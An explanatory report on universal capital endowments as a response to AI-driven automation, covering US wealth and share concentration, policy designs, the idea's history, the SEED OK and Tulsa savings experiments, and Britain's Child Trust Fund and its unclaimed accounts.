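# Universal capital endowments and the public's stake in an automated economy

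## What a capital endowment is and why automation raises the question

A capital endowment is a sum of invested wealth that a person receives outright or in trust, rather than a regular payment. A universal capital endowment would give everyone such a sum, usually at birth or on reaching adulthood, and invest it in assets that earn income, mainly company shares. Governments have run modest versions since the early 2000s, mostly to help children pay for education. Progress in AI has given the idea a second purpose. If machines do more of the work that people now do for pay, a larger share of national income will go to the machines' owners, and most people own very little.

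The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets. The rest, the labour share, goes to people for their work, and most households live on it. How much a shift from labour to capital would widen inequality depends on who owns the assets.

### Who owns wealth and shares

The US Federal Reserve estimates the distribution of American wealth every quarter. It divides the totals for all households among groups using a survey it runs every three years (Federal Reserve, *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*). In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of households held 32.5% of net worth (everything a household owns minus everything it owes), the highest share since the series began in 1989 (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). The next 9% held 36.4%, the 40% below them 28.8%, and the bottom half 2.3%. The bottom half's share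 peaked at 4.1% in 1992 and dropped below 1% after the housing crash.

Company shares are more concentrated than wealth in general. Excluding pensions and retirement accounts, the top tenth of American households own 88% of the value of household stocks and mutual funds, and the bottom half own 0.6%, according to the Fed figures in Liverance (2026), *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5*. Including retirement accounts lowers the top tenth's share to about 82%. Berggruen and Gardels's *Universal Basic Capital* gives the top tenth a higher share, 93% of all equity in 2024. FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, which carries the Fed's June release, also gives the bottom half a very small share, 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026. The difference between 1.1% and 0.6% doesn't prove that poorer households sold shares, since new survey data can also change these estimates.

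More than half of families own some stock, counting funds and retirement accounts, though the share slipped from 58% in 2022 to 56% in 2025, according to Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026). The amounts are very uneven. Among the 19% of families who hold shares directly, the median holding was $30,000 and the average $524,300. A rising market therefore benefits the already rich most. The median net worth of the richest tenth of families rose 31% between 2022 and 2025, to $3.6 million, according to Rugaber's *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). Income inequality narrowed slightly in the same years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), but the richest still pulled further ahead in wealth.

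The effect of a rising capital share follows from simple arithmetic. Call the capital share α. A group that earns a fraction *l* of all wages and a fraction *k* of all capital income receives a fraction *s* of national income:

s = (1 − α)l + αk

When capital's share of national income rises, any group that receives a smaller share of capital income than of wages ends up with a smaller share of the total. For example, a group with 25% of wages (an assumed figure) and 2.3% of capital income (set to match the bottom half's share of wealth) receives 15.9% of national income when capital's share is 40%, but 13.7% when it is 50%. Growth of about 17% in total income would make up the loss in absolute terms, but the group would still have fallen further behind the owners of capital.

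The labour share has been falling, though the 2026 data give little reason to blame AI. It reached a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. From the Second World War until early this century, it had stayed roughly between 60% and 65%, as Reuters noted in *Fed's Barr* (2026). The other 47.2% includes depreciation and some taxes as well as profit. Most of the decline came too early for AI to have caused it, since the labour share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to a chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI, as Roytburg reported in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*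 (2026). In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), the Fed governor Michael Barr saw little evidence of economy-wide job displacement and some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations. In November he still spoke of "relatively little displacement". AI could still have a large effect later, but the case for endowments on grounds of automation rests on a forecast.

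Barr describes two ways the forecast could go. In the first, competition makes AI a cheap commodity, and ordinary workers become more productive. Some evidence supports this outcome. In an experiment that Barr cites, AI cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40%, raised quality by 18%, and helped the weakest performers most. In the second, the advantages of scale in data and computing power leave a few firms dominant, and returns go mainly to their owners. Berggruen and Gardels argue that ownership matters in both cases, relying on the economist Thomas Piketty's condition r > g, under which inequality grows when the return on capital exceeds the growth rate of the economy. Their argument is incomplete, because r > g widens the gap only to the extent that owners reinvest their returns instead of spending them or losing them to tax. A more modest and sounder argument is that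 an endowment works like insurance, since it should pay most in the scenario where wages do worst.

### The policies and how they differ

Several policies are called endowments or compete with them. A child development account (CDA) is a savings or investment account opened for a child, usually with a public deposit, for education or other long-term uses. The Trump Accounts that Congress created in 2025 are the newest American example. A baby bond is a publicly funded trust for a child that is larger for poorer children and paid out in adulthood. Universal basic capital (UBC) is the broadest term and covers any policy that gives everyone their own income-earning assets, sometimes with limits on selling them. A public wealth fund is a state-owned pool of shares and other assets, and the state spends or distributes part of the returns. OpenAI proposed one that would give every citizen a stake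 in AI-driven growth, as Gardels describes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement.

Five design choices separate these policies. The entries below describe typical versions.

| Policy | Size | Who gets more | Time of release | Manager | Right to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
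| CDA | Often $50 to $1,500 at the start | Sometimes poorer children; also children whose families add savings | Usually from 18 | State plan or private firm | Usually restricted before adulthood |
| Baby bond | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | Children from the poorest families | Adulthood | Public trust | None before release, then approved uses |
| UBC | Anything from a small deposit to a large portfolio | Often nobody | Adulthood, retirement, or returns only | Public fund or private firm | Full, limited or none |
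| Public wealth fund | Depends on the fund | Often nobody | Returns only | The state | None |
| UBI | A regular payment with no principal | Nobody | Immediately | No fund required | Nothing to sell |

These choices involve trade-offs. A fixed budget can fund a grant for every child, or one four times as large for the poorest quarter and nothing for the rest. The universal programme may keep more political support. Releasing the money later gives it longer to grow but misses the years when people pay for college or a first home. A ban on selling the stake prevents young adults from spending the whole sum and richer buyers from collecting everyone's shares, but it also removes much of what makes capital useful, such as the chance to start a business with it. A stake that nobody can sell and that pays a yearly dividend gives its owner cash, much like a small UBI.

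Berggruen and Gardels distinguish UBC from UBI more sharply. They regard UBI as redistribution after the fact, which leaves ownership unchanged, and UBC as "pre-distribution", which changes who earns the returns in the first place. The distinction is real, but somebody must still pay for the assets. Several of the programs they use as models, including Singapore's Central Provident Fund and Australia's superannuation system, draw on contributions from employers or employees, which would disappear along with wages. Berggruen and Gardels acknowledge this problem and suggest public seed money, from taxes or from shares that technology companies hand over.

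### The history of the idea

Thomas Paine made the classic proposal in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He argued that the earth was originally the common property of humankind, so private landowners owed everyone else compensation. A tax on inheritances would pay everyone, rich or poor, a capital endowment of £15 at 21 and a basic pension of £10 a year from the age of 50.

The economist James Meade came closest to anticipating the present worry about automation. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), he imagined automation so productive that a few owners grew immensely rich while wages sank. He proposed taxing inheritance and helping small savers to spread private property widely, and called the result a "property-owning democracy", a phrase already in use in British politics. He also considered having the state own part of the nation's capital and pay out the profits,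 a forerunner of today's public wealth funds.

Michael Sherraden, a scholar of social work, made a different case for the idea in *Assets and the Poor* (1991). Sherraden argued that welfare programmes supported consumption and often penalised poor families for saving, while owning assets would change how people planned and what they expected of the future. Sherraden proposed subsidised accounts, ideally starting at birth, and CDAs grew out of that work. In *The Stakeholder Society* (1999), the law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed much larger grants of $80,000 for young American adults, funded at first by a wealth tax. Those who had finished high school could spend the money as they liked.

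Darrick Hamilton and William Darity proposed baby bonds in a 2010 paper on the racial wealth gap. Each child would get a trust that they could use from age 18. The amount would depend on the family's wealth, rising to $50,000 or $60,000 for children in the least wealthy quarter of families. Later versions usually limit what the money can be used for. JPMorgan Chase's *Why Baby Bonds, Why Now?* lists education, a home, a small business and retirement.

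These authors had different goals, which affects what counts as success. A $1,000 account in Sherraden's tradition might be worthwhile if it made a child more likely to go to college, but the same $1,000 would do almost nothing about the future Meade feared.

### Compound growth

An endowment grows by compounding: each year's return itself earns returns in later years. If E is the initial sum, r the yearly real return (the return after inflation) and t the number of years, the final wealth W is

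W = E(1 + r)^t

If $1,000 earns a 5% real return for 18 years, it grows to W = 1,000 × 1.05^18, or about $2,400 in today's money. A payout rate is the percentage of an invested sum that the owner receives each year. At 4%, the $2,400 pays about $96 a year. The principal still grows by roughly 1% a year after the payment if the real return stays at 5%, but it shrinks if the return falls below 4%.

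Small changes in r have a large effect on the balance at 18. At 3% the $1,000 grows to about $1,700, and at 7% to about $3,380. A yearly fee of one percentage point, which lowers the return from 5% to 4%, reduces the balance by about $380. Time matters even more. If left untouched until age 65, the same $1,000 would grow to nearly $24,000 at 5%. Market returns vary from year to year, however, and a 20% fall just before the eighteenth birthday would cut $2,400 to about $1,900.

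Compounding alone does not narrow wealth gaps. Suppose one child has nothing, another has $100,000, and each receives $1,000. If both earn 5% a year, the second child is 101 times as rich as the first both on the day of the grant and 18 years later, while the gap in dollars grows from $100,000 to about $241,000. Any narrowing has to come from the grant itself, the taxes that pay for it, or later differences in saving and returns.

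### Three tests

The evidence on endowments answers three separate questions, and a programme can pass one test and fail the next.

Take-up is the share of eligible people who end up with the account or the money. Opening an account, claiming a deposit and adding savings are different steps, so a single take-up figure can mislead. Automatic enrolment opens an account for everyone eligible without an application, but it does not ensure that a young adult knows about the account years later and claims what is in it.

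Fees, cautious investments and early withdrawals can all leave recipients with less from an endowment. Changes elsewhere in the family's finances can also offset it. If parents respond to a $1,000 deposit in their child's account by saving $1,000 less of their own, the family is no wealthier.

Whether an endowment is large enough to matter depends on its purpose. To pay $12,000 a year from the age of 18, at a 4% payout rate, an endowment must reach $300,000, which requires a deposit of about $125,000 at birth if it earns a 5% real return. Making that deposit for each of the roughly 3.6 million children born in the United States each year would cost about $450 billion a year, compared with $3.6 billion for deposits of $1,000. The net worth of the top 1% rose by about $5.2 trillion, before adjusting for inflation, in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Net Worth Held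 by the Top 1%*.

In the earlier example, a rising capital share reduced the group's share of national income from 15.9% to 13.7%. Suppose a public fund acquired a tenth of all capital, proportionally from every existing owner, and paid its returns equally to everyone. If the group made up half the population, its share of capital income would rise from 2.3% to about 7.1%, and its share of national income would rise to 16.0%, close to its original level.

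## Randomised experiments with children's accounts and matched savings

The main evidence on what a small endowment does for a family comes from two experiments in Oklahoma. In both, researchers chose at random who would receive an offer, so any later difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance is an effect of the offer. SEED for Oklahoma Kids (SEED OK) gave newborns $1,000 each for education and has followed them to age 18. An earlier experiment in Tulsa matched the savings of low-income adults.

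### The design of SEED OK

Michael Sherraden proposed children's accounts in 1991, and the Center for Social Development, which he founded at Washington University in St. Louis, set up SEED OK with the state of Oklahoma to test them. The researchers drew 7,328 infants from the birth records of two three-month periods in 2007, with extra children from African American, American Indian and Hispanic families so that they could study those groups separately. The state treasurer then wrote to the infants' caregivers, mostly mothers, and offered a 50–50 chance of an account with $1,000 in it. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2011) report in *Do Child Development Accounts Promote Account Holding, Saving, and Asset Accumulation* that the caregivers of 2,704 infants joined, 38% of those eligible. After a first interview, a random draw put 1,358 children in the treatment group and 1,346 in the control group.

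For each treatment child, the state opened an account in its 529 plan (a tax-favoured scheme for saving towards college) and deposited $1,000. The state owns this account. Parents cannot withdraw from it, and the money goes directly to a college or trade school. Parents could also open their own 529 account, and received $100 if they did so by spring 2009. Households with a taxable income below $29,000 got a dollar for every dollar they saved in that second account, and those with up to $43,499 got 50 cents. According to the State of Oklahoma's *SEED OK Frequently Asked Questions*, the match could not exceed $250 a year for the first group or $125 for the second, and it ended in 2011. In 2019 the researchers added $200 to the accounts of a random half of the treatment children, and a further $400 if the child was disadvantaged. Control families could open 529 accounts like anyone else, but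 received no money or encouragement.

The planners had wanted to enrol every sampled newborn unless the parents objected, but they needed a Social Security number to open an account and had to ask the parents for it. In *SEED for Oklahoma Kids*, the independent evaluation by the research firm RTI International, Marks, Engelhardt and colleagues (2014) warn that the families who volunteered were probably those who expected to benefit most, so the results may not hold for all of Oklahoma. On the characteristics in the birth records, the volunteers were similar to the families who did not take part. Their mothers had an average of 12.5 years of schooling, compared with 12.2 in the other families.

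### Accounts, balances and parents' own saving

Automatic opening worked almost perfectly, with only one treatment family declining the account, for religious reasons. Without the programme, hardly any of these children would have had a 529 account, even 17 years later, according to Huang, Sherraden and colleagues (2026) in *Wealth Building and Child Development*. The table combines their figures with those from earlier years. The later control averages and gaps are approximate, calculated from the published ratios.

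| Date | Children's age | Share with any 529 account, treatment and control | Average 529 assets per child, treatment and control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | About 2 | 99.9% and 2.3% | $1,080 and $40 (deposits only) | $1,040 |
| December 2011 | 4 | 99.9% and 2.4% | $1,255 and $149 | $1,106 |
| December 2021 | 14 | 100% and 4.4% | $4,373 and $1,290 | $3,090 |
| December 2024 | 17 | 100% and 5% | $5,025 and $1,700 | $3,300 |

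Of the $1,040 gap in June 2009, about $1,000 was the initial deposit, $16 was the bonus for opening a second account, and $2 was matching money. Only $21 came from the families' own saving, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Supporters of the accounts prefer a narrower figure, which counts only savings in accounts that parents had opened themselves. In those accounts, treatment families had saved $47 on average and control families $13, a statistically significant difference. But grandparents, other relatives and friends had saved more for the control children, $28 compared with $15 for the treatment children, which offset over a third of that difference.

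The match had very little effect. To receive it, caregivers had to send in a form allowing the state to check their income, and then make a deposit. By mid-2009, 424 had sent the form and 72 of them had saved money, so 1.8% of the treatment group received matching money.

By the end of 2011, when the match expired, 16% of treatment parents had opened their own account, compared with 0.8% of control parents. Half of those treatment parents had deposited their own money, $1,449 on average. Marks and colleagues estimate that the programme raised the average balance in parents' accounts by $127, but the effect was very uneven. It was zero for the bottom 84% of families, ranked by the size of these balances. It was around $300, including the $100 bonus, for most of the next 10%, and reached about $3,000 near the very top. One family deposited $15,500, or about $11 per family in the treatment group.

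The parents who opened accounts were mostly better off and better educated. Only 4% of mothers who had not finished high school opened one, against 54% of those with more than a college degree. Asked why they had not opened an account, 41% of parents said they could not afford to save and 14% said they had not understood the rules. The automatic deposit made up for much of this difference. Children of the least educated mothers had an average of $4 in parent-owned accounts, and children of the most educated had $1,163. With the state's money and relatives' accounts included, the averages were $1,027 and $2,723.

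After 2011, most of the growth came from market returns. Clancy, Beverly and colleagues (2022) report in *Financial Facts* that the original $1,000 lost value in the financial crisis, then recovered and reached about $2,300 by the end of 2021. The return was about 6% a year, or about 4% in real terms, since consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period. The deposit and its growth make up three-quarters of the gap between the two groups in 2021. Some of the remainder came from the extra deposit in 2019, which averaged between $100 and $300 across the whole treatment group. That leaves perhaps $500 to $700 per child for parents' additional saving, the bonuses and matches, and the returns on all of these.

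Parents' saving also stayed concentrated. *Child Development Accounts and the SEED for Oklahoma Kids Experiment* (Huang, Sherraden and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly 20% of treatment parents had opened an account by 2021, almost five times the control rate, and that those who had made deposits held about $14,000 on average. A few committed savers can therefore move either group's average considerably, which helps explain why the treatment group's lead looks so different as a ratio and in dollars. Its average was 27 times the control group's in 2009 and just under three times by 2024, although the dollar gap had tripled.

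### Whether the families became wealthier

Marks and colleagues used the 2011 survey to check whether parents had offset the deposit by saving less for the child's education outside 529 plans. On average, treatment families held $27 less in such savings than control families, a negligible difference. The bottom 80% of families had no such savings to cut. The deposit did displace other saving higher in the distribution, where treatment families held $100 less at the 85th percentile, $600 less at the 90th and about $1,000 less at the 95th, although the last estimate is imprecise. This supports using endowments to reach poorer children, because the families most likely to offset a public deposit were already saving.

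The survey is too imprecise to show how the accounts affected total household wealth. Average net worth was $12,806 lower in the treatment group than in the control group, where it was $42,476. The margin of error runs from a loss of about $36,000 to a gain of about $10,000, so the difference is not evidence that the accounts did harm. Household wealth varies too much for an experiment of this size to detect the effect of $1,000. The later rounds of account data cover only Oklahoma's 529 plan, so they do not measure total wealth.

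### The first withdrawals

The oldest children reached 18 in 2025. In April 2026, the Center published its first findings on how they used the money, in Huang, Clancy and colleagues (2026), *Early postsecondary use of assets in SEED OK*. By the end of 2025, 150 young people had sent $349,550 to 70 colleges and trade schools, according to the summary in Farrington (2026), *Oklahoma Gave Babies $1,000 In 529 Plans*. The average payment was $2,330, usually the whole balance, and 43% of the payments went to trade schools and two-year colleges. Use varied little with family background, but women were 19% more likely than men to use the money.

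The 150 are only 11% of the treatment group, but many of the others had not enrolled anywhere, and some of those born in the autumn of 2007 were still at school. The researchers estimate that about 64% of the young people they expected to enrol used the account in their first eligible term, which would mean that about a third of likely students started without claiming money that was already theirs. OKW News' *State Treasurer Todd Russ Launches Initiative to Deliver SEED OK 529 Scholarships* describes the treasurer's campaign urging graduates to use the money. Confusion about the accounts dates back to at least the 2011 survey, in which 277 treatment parents wrongly said they had opened an account of their own.

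None of these figures measures the accounts' effect on college enrolment. Measuring it would require comparing enrolment in the two groups over several years. A young person who would have enrolled anyway still gains $2,330, but for them the account is a modest scholarship rather than the change in prospects Sherraden had in mind.

### Expectations, parenting and children's behaviour

If Sherraden was right that owning assets changes people's outlook, the accounts should affect mothers and children long before anyone spends the money, and $1,000 could benefit them much more than the things it buys.

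Two analyses of the 2011 survey, conducted when the children were about four, reached different conclusions. Marks and colleagues found no significant difference between the treatment and control groups in mothers' optimism, depression, attitudes to parenting or hopes for the child's future, in learning materials at home, or in the child's behaviour. About 22% of treatment mothers and 25% of control mothers said they felt overwhelmed by their responsibilities, and the groups were practically the same on the four parenting questions combined, which came from a standard questionnaire, the Parenting Stress Index. Expectations had little room to rise, since 92% of control mothers already expected their child to go to college. One behaviour item stood out, with long tantrums common for 4.6% of treatment children and 8.2% of control children. The evaluators dismissed this difference as a fluke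 because they saw no reason why a savings account would affect tantrums.

The team that runs SEED OK draws more favourable conclusions from the same survey. In the 2024 brief, Huang and colleagues conclude that the accounts helped mothers keep high expectations, eased their symptoms of depression, reduced punitive parenting and improved children's social and emotional development. They put the effects at around 0.10 standard deviations, similar to those of Head Start, the federal preschool programme. An effect of that size would move an average mother from the 50th to about the 54th percentile of the control group. Some effects were larger among disadvantaged families.

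Part of the disagreement is about how much evidence to require. With about 2,270 mothers in the survey, an effect of 0.10 would typically pass the usual 5% test of significance but fail the 1% test that the RTI evaluators used because they were making many comparisons. They also warned that the sample, which was sized to detect effects on saving, might be too small to detect psychological ones. But the stricter threshold doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because most of their results were far from significant even at 5%. The choice of questions and subgroups also matters. The evaluators broke these outcomes down by race and ethnicity but not by income, while the team's larger effects are among the disadvantaged. An effect that appears mainly in one subgroup deserves less confidence than one in the full sample, particularly when another reasonable analysis of the full sample finds nothing.

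The third survey took place in 2020, when the children were about 13, as Sun, Huang and Sherraden (2025), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Child Development Accounts on Parental Educational Expectations*, describe. It reached 67% of the original families. Huang and colleagues, in their 2026 summary, give results for six outcomes, and all six favour the treatment group:

| Outcome in the 2020 survey | Reported effect | Significance |
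|---|---|---|
| Mother expects graduate school | Odds 1.37 times as high | Below 10% |
| Mother has kept up her expectations | Odds 1.41 times as high | Below 10% |
| Preparation for college | 0.09 points higher on the study's scale | Below 5% |
| Parent and child engage over education | 0.64 points higher | Below 10% |
| Child's hope | 0.28 points higher | Below 10% |
| Child's behaviour problems | 0.12 standard deviations lower, mainly anxiety | Below 10% |

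Only the result for college preparation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The two results on expectations come from answers given before the pandemic. If 25% of control mothers expected their child to go to graduate school, odds 1.37 times as high would mean that about 31% of treatment mothers did. Six results in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one of them, but they are far from independent, since they come from the same families and a hopeful mother is likely to answer many questions hopefully.

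In longer interviews with 40 treatment mothers, some said the account gave them hope, and one under heavy financial pressure said it made her feel "a whole lot better". Interviews with the treatment group alone cannot show how control mothers felt about their children's future.

The team also campaigns for the policy, and Sherraden, who first proposed it, is a co-author of most of the reports. The 2024 brief recommends a national programme and notes that seven states have adopted variations of the model. According to Farrington, the experiment also influenced the design of the federal Trump Accounts. The team's advocacy matters little for the financial results, because the balances come from the records of the firm that manages the 529 plan, but it matters more for the surveys, where researchers choose which scales and subgroups to use and how strongly to state a weak result. In their 2026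 summary, Huang and colleagues write that the findings "confirm the significant and lasting positive impacts" of early asset building, which is too strong for effects mostly significant only at 10%. The 2024 brief also credits SEED OK with enrolling about 36,000 low-income children, but the treatment group had only 1,358 children of all incomes, so this number must be a projection to all births in the state.

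Even if the psychological effects are real, it is hard to know what caused them. Besides the money, treatment families received regular account statements, letters and postcards about saving, two children's books, and a T-shirt reading "Future College Graduate". Control families got none of this. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "asset holding itself made the difference", but they rule out only the effect of spending the money, not the effect of 12 years of messages about college. The extra deposit in 2019 allows a cleaner test, because all the treatment families had received the early messages but only half got the new money.

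### Matched savings for adults in Tulsa

The Tulsa experiment began in 1998 as part of the American Dream Demonstration, a programme of individual development accounts. In these accounts, public or charitable money matches the savings of low-income adults when they spend them on an approved purpose. Around 1,100 people took part. The treatment group could have up to $750 of savings a year matched for three years. The match was two dollars for each dollar saved if they bought a home, and one for one if they used the money for education, a business, home repairs or retirement. A participant who saved the full $2,250 could put $6,750 towards a house. This offer was much larger than SEED OK's, but people with little money had to save to receive any of it.

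The offer of matched savings seemed at first to help renters buy homes. *Effects of Individual Development Accounts on Asset Purchases and Saving Behavior* (Mills and colleagues, 2008) found that after four years the offer had raised home ownership by 7 to 11 percentage points among people who were renting at the start. It also reduced these renters' financial assets outside retirement accounts by $700 to $1,000, presumably because they had spent savings on their homes. Nam and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that the experiment had no significant effect on net worth. Nearly everyone in the treatment group opened an account, but many later withdrew all their money for purposes that did not qualify for the match.

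The effect on home ownership did not last. Grinstein-Weiss and colleagues (2013), in *Long-Term Impacts of Individual Development Accounts on Homeownership among Baseline Renters*, interviewed participants again about ten years after they had joined. Renters in the control group had bought homes quickly once the experiment ended and had largely caught up. By 2009 the remaining effects on home ownership, years spent as an owner and home equity were small and statistically insignificant. Most likely, the match led people to make purchases sooner that they would have made anyway, since they had to buy before the offer ran out. Buying a few years sooner can still benefit a family, but the four-year results alone would have greatly overstated the gain.

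Matching can increase saving when the offer is simple. Nam and colleagues cite an experiment at H&R Block, a chain of tax preparers, in which low-income clients were much more likely to put money into a retirement account when staff offered a match on the spot. A federal tax credit of similar value had much less effect. In SEED OK, parents had to open an account, send in a form and then save to get the match, and almost nobody received it. An automatic deposit is therefore better than a match for an endowment meant to reach everyone. Maine's programme for newborns switched from applications to automatic deposits.

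### Larger sums, whole economies and money without conditions

Both experiments tested sums far smaller than the endowments proposed as an answer to automation, and there is no sound way to scale up their results. If $1,000 improves a mother's outlook by 0.10 standard deviations, $20,000 will not improve it by 2, which would lift an average mother above almost everyone in the control group. A larger sum could also have effects that $1,000 is too small to produce. In the 2011 survey, the control families' financial assets outside 529 plans averaged $18,722. A deposit of $20,000 per child would exceed that average, and parents might well work less, borrow more or stop saving for retirement. The finding that poorer families did not cut back their education savings does little to predict how parents would respond to a larger deposit, because those families had no education savings to cut.

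The experiments were also too small to affect prices, wages or taxes. About 55,000 children were born in Oklahoma in 2007, and only 1,358 joined the treatment group. If every young American arrived at college with $20,000, colleges might raise their fees, and if everyone could use the money for a house, sellers in places with few homes would take some of it by charging more. A national programme would also have to be funded through taxes or borrowing, whereas charitable foundations paid for most of SEED OK. Comparing randomly assigned families cannot measure these effects, because they would reach the treatment and control groups alike. For the same reason, neither experiment can show whether broad ownership of capital would protect people from a fall in wages.

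The experiments also do not show what young adults would do with capital that they were free to spend, invest or sell. The Oklahoma accounts pay colleges and trade schools directly, so young people cannot waste the money, but they also cannot use it to start a business or get through unemployment. Some low-income savers in Tulsa valued access to their money enough to give up a two-for-one match. However, they were withdrawing their own savings, perhaps often in an emergency, and an 18-year-old who receives a large grant might behave quite differently.

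## Government programmes that handed out capital before 2025

The experiments in Oklahoma and Tulsa involved a few thousand families and limited what they could do with the money. Britain opened accounts for 6.3 million children, who could spend the balance on anything once they turned 18. Israel has covered every child since 2017, and Maine and Connecticut have smaller programmes for newborns. In the 1990s, Russia and Czechoslovakia distributed shares in state industry to most of their citizens. Unlike the experiments, none of these programmes had a randomly chosen control group, so they are weaker evidence on whether accounts change how families behave, but better evidence on whether people collect the money, how long governments keep paying, and who owns the assets years later.

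### Britain's Child Trust Fund

The Labour government launched the Child Trust Fund in 2005 and backdated it to children born from September 2002. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, gives the fullest account in its *Investigation into Child Trust Funds* (2023). HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax office, sent parents a voucher, normally for £250, to open an account with a bank, mutual society or other approved provider. Poorer children got a further £250. If parents had not used the voucher within a year, HMRC opened an account for the child and the provider invested the money in shares. Relatives and friends could add savings, and the returns were tax-free.

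Every eligible child therefore got an account, but HMRC had to open 28% of them. It opened about 40% of the accounts for children from low-income families and about 22% of the others. The balances in April 2012, calculated here from the National Audit Office's totals, already differed widely:

| Type of account | Number | Average balance |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, opened by HMRC | 1.7 million | About £490 |
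| Shares with a cap on fees, opened by parents | 3.1 million | About £900 |
| Cash, opened by parents | 1.0 million | About £800 |
| Other share accounts, opened by parents | 257,000 | About £1,500 |

The children in the first row had probably received the most from the state, since half of them qualified for the low-income payment. They still had the smallest balances, largely because their families added less. In the year to April 2012, 11% of low-income children's accounts received private payments, averaging £202, compared with 27% of the other accounts, averaging £342. Across all accounts in each group, that is about £22 for a poorer child and £92 for a better-off one. Between 2005 and 2021, families and friends paid in £5.7 billion, nearly three times as much as the government.

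In surveys, families with more educated parents were also more likely to pay into a Child Trust Fund. *Whatever happened to the Child Trust Fund?* (McKay, Tian and Lymer, 2023) found that 35% of families with a graduate parent had contributed, compared with 12% of those where no parent had any qualifications.

It is less clear whether the accounts led families to save more in total. HMRC's evaluation used interviews in 2010 with about 2,000 parents of eligible children and 500 parents of ineligible children. It found no significant overall effect on the amount saved for children. Children whose families did not own their home had about £618 more because of the scheme, more than the government's usual deposit. This fits the Oklahoma finding that poorer families had few savings to cut back in response, though an effect that appears in only one subgroup could be due to chance.

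McKay and colleagues used a much larger source, six rounds of the official Wealth and Assets Survey covering about 30,000 children. After adjusting for income, education and other family characteristics, they estimated that eligibility raised a child's savings by £426 in 2002 prices. The government's deposit and its growth could account for most of that increase. They found little evidence that parents or children had acquired a habit of saving, one of the scheme's official aims. Because eligibility depended on birth date, the eligible and ineligible children were born at different times, and statistical adjustment can only partly separate the scheme's effect from other changes over time.

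Even so, the scheme gave savings to many children who would otherwise have had none. In the 2016–18 round, the median eligible child had £700 and the median ineligible child had nothing. A quarter of eligible children had £2,500 or more.

Providers could charge an annual fee of up to 1.5% of the balance on the standard share accounts, and the largest providers apparently charged the maximum. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a deposit of £250 grows to about £602 over 18 years with no fee, but only to about £464 with a 1.5% fee, which is 23% less. The National Audit Office estimated that providers could be earning up to £100 million a year in fees from customers who had mostly not chosen an account on price and in many cases had not chosen one at all.

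### Abolition and its effects

The Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition, which took office in May 2010, cut Child Trust Fund payments to £50, or £100 for poorer children, from August and stopped them for children born after 2 January 2011. The scheme had cost £387 million in its last full financial year before the election, and the new government was looking for quick savings. It replaced the scheme with the Junior ISA, a tax-free account that parents have to open themselves. Only children in long-term public care still receive a government deposit, of £200.

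Children kept their existing accounts, but the government paid the accounts less attention. HMRC published no statistics on the scheme between 2013 and 2021, did not chase all the providers that failed to send in data, and can no longer tell which accounts it opened itself or which received the extra money for poorer families. From 2011, if nobody was paying into an account, its provider had to send statements only after the child's 10th, 15th and 17th birthdays, instead of every year. Families were most likely to forget these accounts. Families moved house, and some never knew about the money. In a 2019 YouGov poll, one in six parents of children aged 8 to 16 had not heard of the scheme, and one in five of those who had used the voucher did not know which provider held the account.

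### The unclaimed accounts

The first Child Trust Fund holders turned 18 in September 2020. By April 2021, 320,000 accounts had matured and their owners had claimed 55% of them. The number of unclaimed accounts has grown ever since, from almost 430,000 (HMRC, 2023, *Almost 430,000 young people urged to claim their cash*) to 827,000 in April 2026 (tax-office statistics in Yurday, 2026, *How to find a Child Trust Fund*). The 827,000 accounts held £2,310 on average, or about £1.9 billion in all.

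The total is growing partly because more people in the scheme have become adults. About 3.8 million accounts had matured by April 2026, so the unclaimed share was 22%, half the share five years earlier. Young people often take a year or two to collect the money. According to a Treasury answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Trust Fund* (2025), 295,000 of the accounts unclaimed in April 2025 had matured within the past year and 463,000 before that. Dividing these numbers by the accounts opened for each year's births suggests that about 39% of the newest accounts and 18% of the older ones were unclaimed. The true shares are probably a little higher, because some families had moved the money into a Junior ISA before the child turned 18.

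Some people leave their accounts unclaimed because they have decided to keep the money invested, while others forget the account or cannot find it, according to HM Treasury's *Government steps up drive to reconnect young people* (2026). More than 27,000 of the unclaimed accounts in 2025 held £10,000 or more, according to AJ Bell's *Government urges 758,000 young people to come forward*, and a family that built up a balance of that size probably remembers it. However, the official count of claimed accounts includes some that providers had transferred automatically to adult ISAs, as LADbible's *820,000 people aged 18 to 24 urged to check* (2026) notes, and some of their owners may also be unaware of the money.

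HMRC opened accounts automatically to protect children whose parents did nothing, but these accounts are the most likely to go unclaimed. At the end of 2024 young adults had still not collected half of the HMRC-opened accounts that had matured, reports the financial journalist Paul Lewis in *Tell teens the news*. The Share Foundation, a charity that manages accounts for children in care, examined about 82,000 HMRC-opened accounts at one provider in 2020 and concluded that 86% of the owners were unaware of them. This figure is probably too high, because the charity counted all owners whose parents had never contacted the provider as unaware, and a child can learn about an account in other ways. But many owners clearly did not know about their accounts.

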